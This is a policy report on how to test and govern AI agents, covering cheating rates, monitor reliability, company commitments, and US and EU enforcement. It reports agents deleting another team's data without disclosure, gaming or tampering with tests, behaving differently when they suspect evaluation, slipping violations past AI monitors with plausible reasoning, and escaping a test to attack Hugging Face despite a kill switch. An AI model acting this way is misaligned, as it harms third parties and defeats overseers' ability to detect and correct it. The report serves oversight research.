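Many tests of agents check only whether the agent completed the task, so they miss errors along the way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done, but it would have passed a test that checked only for free space.

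CAISI found another kind of false success when it reviewed records of earlier tests. NIST says some agents had solved tasks with information that would not be available in the situation the test was meant to imitate. A test that checks only the answer would count these as successes. UK AISI looks for such cases with an automated monitor that reads all of an agent's reasoning and actions. It counts any step that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope as cheating. The monitor may miss some cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimums.

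*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* recommends checking intermediate steps partly because the outcome of a diplomatic decision may not be clear for years. It also warns against relying on a single good result, citing 2025 research by Kapoor and colleagues. Benchmarks get gamed, and test questions can leak into training data. Keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan does, helps prevent leaks. In July, NIST launched a testing program that uses data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

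No testing body has enough people to read every step of thousands of long runs, so testers use AI models as monitors, and these make mistakes too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by an earlier OpenAI model. Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the earlier model's full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain why, but a plausible written excuse can make a violation look acceptable. UK AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, but it had little choice of monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

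Errors of this size can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a rule allows five break-in attempts in 1,000 runs and the monitor flags four. The true number is about five if the monitor misses 19% of attempts, but about eight if it misses 51%, in which case the model should have failed. A standard should therefore require testers to plant known violations in the records, measure how many the monitor misses and correct the score.

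### What a cheating score can support

Gray Swan's tracker includes one of the largest public comparisons of how agents behave. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks across 11 environments, and repeated each variant five times. A run counted as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. A model's score is the share of its runs that counted as cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

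| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These scores can distinguish models that are far apart, but the margin of error is too wide to separate those with similar scores. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Under a 5% limit, Opus 5.5 would pass, but it might fail if Gray Swan repeated the test. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail by a wide margin. A government could reasonably use the scores to decide which models to inspect more closely or keep out of sensitive contracts, but it could not fairly ban a model over a difference of two or three percentage points.

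The score also gives equal weight to acts of very different seriousness, so an agent that fakes a test result counts the same as one that deletes another team's file. A rule about break-ins would need a separate count of crossed boundaries, and many more runs to make that count reliable. A good score for cheating also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI models but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers.

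Gray Swan wants cheating rates close to zero because it sees small-scale cheating as a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Anthropic research from August, cited by Faisal, provides some evidence for this. Models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

A high score is therefore a useful warning, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety. Christiano argues that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a law set a maximum cheating rate, developers would train their models to get below it, and some of the drop might be cheating that is better hidden. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells private tests to developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

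### Models that recognize tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In a study OpenAI published in November, also reported by Exame, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model. In real sessions with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%.

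If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its score will overstate how well it behaves in everyday work. A standard that relies on testing alone could then approve a model that breaks rules in that work. If the model breaks into a system during a test, that still counts against it, whether or not it suspected the test.

Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, but they also need to compare the results with what happens in real use. If an agent crossed boundaries in 0.1% of test runs and 1% of real sessions, the test would be missing something. The standard would therefore have to require companies to keep records of real sessions and show them to the testers, while protecting customers' private data.

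### Provisional standards or disclosure first

Governments could write standards now and revise them as tests improve. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods, while AI is advancing much faster. It proposes that companies adopt rough rules early, find the faults in practice and keep correcting them, as they do with their products. Critics should then judge a company by how often it revises its rules and whether it settles the open questions, rather than by the rigor of its first version.

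Britain is taking this approach. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop good practice with companies, which could later contribute to formal standards. It says the institute does not want to impose requirements. In its November letter, the institute promised that within weeks it would produce draft voluntary standards on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami.

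Other countries have made less progress on testing agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance at a meeting in July, where its members were still discussing basic problems in testing agents.

Setting a threshold too early can do harm. Kasirzadeh found that companies' safety frameworks lacked a rigorous justification for their thresholds and needed better ways to hold a developer accountable for rating a dangerous model as safe. If a government wrote such a threshold into law, the public might trust it more than they should, and correcting it could take years. Karnofsky accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress.

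Regulators could instead require companies to disclose their methods, results and incidents, and set thresholds once there is enough evidence. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 voluntary reports from users of AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 237 of them as unauthorized access and rated 121 of all the reports as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks the agents carried out without trouble, so the collection cannot show how often agents misbehave. If the law required companies to report the number of agent sessions along with the incidents, a regulator could calculate a rate.

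But incident reports arrive after the harm, and companies can report only what they notice. Anthropic took more than four months to discover that one of its models had filed a visa application in May. It is therefore better to set thresholds now for dangers that testers can already measure, since waiting for more reports would mean accepting avoidable incidents. Waiting makes more sense when testers cannot yet measure a danger, because any threshold would be little more than a guess.

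| Risk | What today's measurements support | What a stricter rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A provisional threshold for ability and for resistance to known jailbreaks | Larger test budgets and attacks that nobody has published |
| Biological weapons | A provisional threshold for safeguards; confidential reports to government on ability | Evidence that substitute tasks predict real danger |
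| Agents' conduct over long tasks | A required test method and full records; an investigation after a high score | Similar rates in tests and in real use |
| Loss of control | Reports of incidents, near misses and violations that monitors missed | Evidence on which warning signs come before a serious failure |
| AI speeding up its own development | Regular disclosure in units common to all companies | Evidence of how those units relate to the pace of new models |

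Provisional numbers are easier to correct if they are not in the statute. Congress could require testing and reporting by law and let an agency set the thresholds, with a fixed date for reviewing each one. An old threshold should stay in force until the agency replaces it, because companies that found it too strict would otherwise gain from delaying the review.

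## Do companies keep their commitments?

Whoever sets a threshold, the developer usually runs the model, holds the records and decides how quickly to act on a bad result. Most evidence on whether developers keep their commitments comes from voluntary agreements, because the binding laws are new. Researchers have scored companies on two sets of voluntary commitments, the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul summit commitments.

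### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect the weights from theft, share information about dangers, and label AI-generated images and sound. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the agreement. The promise to protect model weights, for example, has three indicators, covering security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point on an indicator only if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024. Two researchers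 scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Among the later signatories of the Accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments.

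The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies did best on labeling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but those that made no images or sound got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

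The scores cover one agreement up to the end of 2024. They don't show how the same companies behaved in 2026, or what they would have done without the agreement. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit, developers promised to define the risks they would not accept, explain how they would stay below them, and hold back any model they could not make safe enough. They also promised to publish a safety framework, which is the easiest of the promises to verify. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, some of which joined after the summit, and reports that eight had not published a framework by November 2025, about 18 months after Seoul. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and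 01.AI).

The other 12 companies' frameworks vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, a low score does not mean that a company broke a promise. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could have promised much more using existing practices.

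Many of the promises are also worded so loosely that they would be hard to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and none scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often depend on undefined words such as "severe". Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

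### What the scores leave out

Both studies rely on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they had done. A developer with excellent security could therefore score zero because it didn't disclose its practices, sometimes for good reason.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging how good the commitment was or whether staff followed it.

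OpenAI's record shows how much a company's practice can differ from its published commitments. It had the highest score for 2024, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company would notice an agent leaving its test environment. The scores are more useful for identifying promises that nobody can check than for ranking companies by how safely they work.

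### California's law in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Within six weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". As of early December, no company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

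California was still preparing to enforce the law. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treated several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

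The public knows little about what companies have filed. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services their incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was even a reportable incident. According to National Law Review's summary of the law, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control counts if it results in death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The attack might still count under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls.

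Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. He opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed the company the same week it signed the Accord, and sued on November 16 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators.

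According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as a single violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the court-ordered changes would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

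The case could make voluntary promises riskier to break, because the state argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, California could use the same argument against a company that broke the Accord, much as the FTC could under federal law. But such enforcement comes after the harm, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### The European Union's first requests

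The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine makers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. It sent its first binding requests for information before the end of the month. About ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, received questions about safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. They had to explain how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. Other companies received questions about copyright and training data.

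A company that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The companies replied, and on November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents they had had and how many had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

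Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said developers had reported incidents as the law requires, but her officials still lacked an overall picture. They had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer under these rules or opened a formal investigation of one. Uuk reports that in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the research group behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, expects the first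 three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The six months end in early February 2027.

Neither law has produced enough results yet to show that companies obey binding rules better than they keep promises. But companies have already given answers under the EU's AI Act that voluntary agreements did not require. Meta, for example, has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the Act still applies to it, and the European Commission can question the company under threat of a fine.

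### Fear of accidents and pressure from rivals

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that self-interest will make companies keep them. After a serious accident, a developer could lose its customers, its best engineers and a great deal of money in court. Jensen Huang made a similar point in September, when Dario Amodei proposed that the leading American developers slow down together. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Huang disagreed, saying that laboratories with unsafe experiments should shut down and that developers carry enormous liability for any damage.

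OpenAI's conduct that month supports the argument. Days before the Accord, the company halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Tom's Hardware describes an agent that got past several safeguards and kept going after someone activated a "kill switch". OpenAI said it had made similar pauses before and would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Israel National News reports that the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements. Both decisions were substantive, because a developer loses time to its rivals when it stops training or shelves a finished model.

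OpenAI's actions are still limited evidence that promises are enough. The company tightened its controls in response to the July attack, but the escape still happened, and OpenAI paused only after it. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, and its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. California had also been investigating the company since August. OpenAI might have paused anyway, but the episode is not evidence of how a developer acts when no prosecutor is investigating it.

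Other evidence suggests competition weakens promises. Amodei, Altman and Musk all wanted a joint slowdown, which suggests that none of them thought their company could slow down much alone without falling behind. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. If another developer releases a model with weak safeguards, these companies can do the same without breaking their own rules. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will sell products they have not tested enough. She also suspects some of the industry's warnings about its own products are marketing.

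Both pressures are real, but they affect different promises. Customers can punish a company for faults they see in its products, but they cannot see how it stores its model weights or supervises its experiments. Weight security was the weakest area in the 2023 commitments. The victims may also not be customers, as with the organizations that models attacked during tests. Self-interest is therefore a better reason to trust promises about public products than promises about internal work, where most of the incidents of 2026 began.

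### Signs to look for in early 2027

The Accord's first deadlines fall on December 31 and January 31, and the companies can meet most of them with an announcement. The White House published the commitments in a post on X, Stan reports. Anyone who wants to check whether companies keep their commitments should save a copy of that post and of each company's roadmap, since developers have changed their safety documents before without explaining why.

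| When | Evidence that a company is keeping the Accord | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | It names its auditor and says that the audit covers training runs and internal models | It says only that it has hired someone, or limits the audit to public products |
| Early January | Its roadmap gives dates and results that an outsider could check | The roadmap lists areas for future work |
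| Early February | It publishes its minimum standards, in terms that allow comparison with the other five companies | It says that standards exist |
| Early February | It says when the board committee met, who sits on it and what evidence it reviewed | The committee has not met, or heard only from managers |
| After the next incident | The company finds and discloses the incident itself within days | The victim, a journalist or a regulator discloses it first |
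| By the end of March | It reports what it has done on each commitment and when the audit will finish | It has published nothing since the January deadline |

The March date comes from a recommendation by Wang and colleagues that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. The Accord does not require this report or most of the other disclosures in the table, so a company that publishes nothing might still be keeping its commitments. But outsiders would be unable to tell, just as they could not tell whether most companies had kept their promises to protect model weights.

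The next incident will probably be better evidence of whether companies are keeping their commitments than the January announcements, because a company cannot choose when an incident happens. If the new internal teams work, developers should find incidents within days and before the victims do, unlike in the Hugging Face and visa cases. A rise in reported incidents in early 2027 could therefore be a good sign, if the companies found most of them themselves.

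It would be a stronger sign if a company delayed a release because its auditor or board committee objected, and disclosed the reason. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were its own decisions. A delay at an auditor's request would show that someone outside management can change a decision, as the Accord's third and fourth layers are meant to allow.

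## Who was invited when standards were written, and did it matter?

The six Accord companies are writing the minimum standards that their own auditors will check them against. Critics expect standards written this way to favor the companies. One way to test this is to compare the company-only meetings of 2026 with processes that included other people.

In 2026 the White House discussed the June order, the August framework and the Accord mainly with AI companies, though the Super Intelligence Force has since promised to hear from others. Three earlier processes, two of which finished in 2025, were more open.

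| | EU Code of Practice | California expert group | NIST consortium | White House meetings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | European Commission | Governor Gavin Newsom | NIST | White House |
| Participants | 13 independent experts as drafters; about 1,000 companies, civil society groups and academics as commenters | 23 authors from universities and a think tank | More than 280 companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies | AI companies |
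| Public drafts | Three | One | Some early drafts | None released officially |
| Time taken | September 2024 to July 2025 | Late 2024 to June 2025 | Since 2023, with no end date | About two months for the August framework; about a week for the Accord |
| Result | A code on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | A 53-page report | Test methods and early drafts of standards | An unpublished framework and a page of commitments |
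| Legal force | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it obeys the AI Act | None, though SB 53 followed it | None | None |

### How Europe drafted its Code

The EU's AI Act states the duties of companies that make general-purpose models in broad terms, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs published a draft, took comments from participants, decided what to change, and published another draft. They released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March, gave participants until March 30 to answer a survey, and put up a website to explain the text to everyone else.

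IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the Code was due in May 2025. It arrived in July, which left companies about three weeks to study it before their legal duties began on August 2. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved it in August. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists some of the companies that signed.

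The first two drafts of the Code required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional. The final Code requires developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also tells them to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, which partly restored the earlier requirement.

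The other provision concerned training data that developers get from others. The first draft would have required developers to check whether a supplier respected copyright before signing a contract with it. By the third draft, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier had honored copyright owners' requests to be left out. The final Code dropped the measure. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts five copyright measures in the final text, including one on honoring such requests when a company's own software collects material from the web.

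The drafts do not record who asked for either change. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, blames the big technology companies in *Coded for Privileged Access*. It quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in Europe. The third draft came out that March. This timing makes company influence plausible, but it does not show that Meta's paper caused either change, because the chairs received comments from many other participants and the US government was also pressing the Commission. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the American mission to the EU sent a letter objecting to the Code.

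### The complaint about privileged access

According to Kroet, the campaigners said that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much less direct contact with them. The European Writers' Council, itself a participant, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies special access as the drafting neared its end.

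Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaigners were also preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

Before the drafting started, the Commission said in its plan for the process that it would invite developers to separate workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them, and that it would share the minutes with all participants.

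That reason applies better to some questions than to others. A developer knows how long a thorough test takes and which records its engineers can keep, so the chairs would have written a worse Code without consulting developers. But a developer has no special knowledge of whether large-scale discrimination is serious enough to belong on the list. A civil rights lawyer had at least as much to offer on that question, but less opportunity to speak. Minutes help only partly, because a participant who reads them afterwards cannot respond to a claim while the chairs are still discussing it.

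Industry also objected. Project DisCo, a technology trade association's blog, wrote that the drafting "went off track early in the process" and departed from what the AI Act had settled. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the drafting was balanced, because each side may have asked for more than it expected to get.

### California's governor asks experts before signing a law

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an auditor every year. Newsom objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, even though smaller models could also be dangerous, and said he wanted rules based on more evidence.

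He then convened a group of experts, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished its report on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

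*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had no AI developer among its authors, but the group still wasn't neutral on the question that had led to its creation. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI start-up. The governor, who had just vetoed the bill, chose the members and could be fairly sure that they would not ask him to revive it.

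The group studied earlier cases of regulation and set out principles for a law. It favored public disclosure of safety practices, protection for employees who report dangers, a system for reporting incidents, and independent assessment of models. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called the report a positive step forward.

Wiener was already working on a new bill, SB 53, which at first included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025, weeks after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and presented them as a way to carry out the group's recommendations. According to the California Compute website, which hosts Bommasani and Singer's report, the report informed the law's final provisions. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after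 he vetoed SB 1047.

This is the clearest example of an executive who first convened experts and then signed a law that followed much of their advice. The experts had influence partly because the governor had vetoed the senator's last bill, which gave the senator a strong reason to copy from a report the governor had commissioned. The group also supported independent assessment, but SB 53 requires no audit, so on that point it is weaker than both the report and the vetoed bill.

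President Trump could use the same method. He could threaten to veto any bill, though not the Accord companies' internal standards, and legislators would pay attention to a report from a group he had chosen.

### NIST's consortium and its change of purpose

NIST's AI consortium has the widest membership of the three. NIST lists Amazon, Anthropic and Apple as members, along with Apollo Research, Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, the advocacy organization Black in AI, and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. State and local governments also belong, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

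Any organization can apply if it has expertise, products, data or models to contribute. NIST chooses among complete applications in the order they arrive, and each new member signs a research agreement. These conditions keep the work technical, but they also favor organizations that can spare an engineer for months, so a small consumer group could qualify and still be unable to take part.

Six task groups do the work. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards organizations. Another is producing templates for describing data sets and models, and a third is looking for gaps in the science of testing. None of these products binds a company by itself.

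Members have little control over the consortium's purpose. NIST set it up as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, but on May 29, 2026, it dropped "Safety Institute" from the name and announced a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of the administration's change of approach to AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope or leave, and having 280 members did not give them more say in that choice. NIST did restart a group on chemical and biological security, so some safety work continues.

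Participation also narrows after the first stage. Once a zero draft goes to a private standards organization, only people whose employers can pay for years of meetings shape it, and large companies can afford this most easily.

### Regulatory capture and how companies gain influence

Critics fear regulatory capture in all these processes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that officials wrote on their own is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company proposed.

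In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts which kinds of influence mattered most in American AI policy. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American civil society organizations and four with people at European and British ones.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies decide which problems and solutions officials discuss |
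| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold unwelcome facts and publicize welcome ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives because of their expertise or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage or build ties with journalists |

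The most common answer fits the events of 2026 well. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the Accord, so other executives and officials started from a list of internal controls rather than, say, a duty to report incidents. For this reason, one European interviewee thought the stage before any draft exists might be the most important. A former congressional staff member said companies also set the agenda by moving arguments into technical details that officials cannot follow.

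Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. In the older theory of capture, big companies instead want strict rules, because these keep out small competitors. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

Most interviewees also did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The evidence is further limited by a small, non-random sample that included nobody working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how many interviews named a channel, but a channel that everyone mentions may still change few decisions. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, so they would often disagree about whether a particular rule served the public. All the interviews took place two years before the Accord.

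A newer and more critical study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI companies' influence now threatens the rule of law. It proposes binding rules for contacts between government and industry. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists the paper's examples, including lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and former policymakers who take jobs with AI companies. These examples document what companies do to gain influence, but it is harder to show that a rule would have been different without those efforts, as the European drafts illustrate.

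### What outsiders contribute when they can write in

Public comments offer a way to compare what different groups contribute. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. At equal length, comments from civil society groups contained about 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from universities 2.4 times as many. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which represent businesses, cited more laws and government documents than businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies make informal arguments and leave the legal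 ones to their associations.

Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments alone. They point out that companies have much stronger advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress than in public comments. A meeting open only to companies adds to those advantages and leaves out the groups that document their claims most thoroughly.

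Citations are an imperfect measure of a comment's value. A developer's most useful contribution may be an unpublished fact, such as how often its monitoring software fails, which has no source to cite. The study also excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary people's contributions. And a well-documented comment may change nothing. Love's research on 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

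### Whom the public trusts to set the rules

Polls in 2026 asked about this in different ways, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered. The polls in the table are AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AIPI campaigns for AI safety rules, and Navigator is a progressive polling project.

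| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Who should have "a great deal" of responsibility? (each rated separately) | Technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| AIPI, June | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies set safety standards and judge themselves, or should the federal government do both? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
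| Verasight, June | 1,690 adults | Who should generally have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Navigator Research, October | Americans nationwide | Which three bodies do you trust most to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none of those listed 17% |

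AIPI's wording probably raised support for government standards, since it called them "clear" and described company standards as ones that companies would grade themselves. It also left out the option of an independent body, which came first by a wide margin when Navigator offered it. The Fox News result looks more favorable to companies, but people may hold the industry responsible because it makes the product, without trusting it to write the rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found both attitudes. Respondents wanted companies and government to share the job and tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves.

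Independent experts also came first in Fathom's *AI Governance*, with 71%, but technology companies followed with 61%, ahead of federal agencies with 51%. So the public does not consistently prefer officials to companies.

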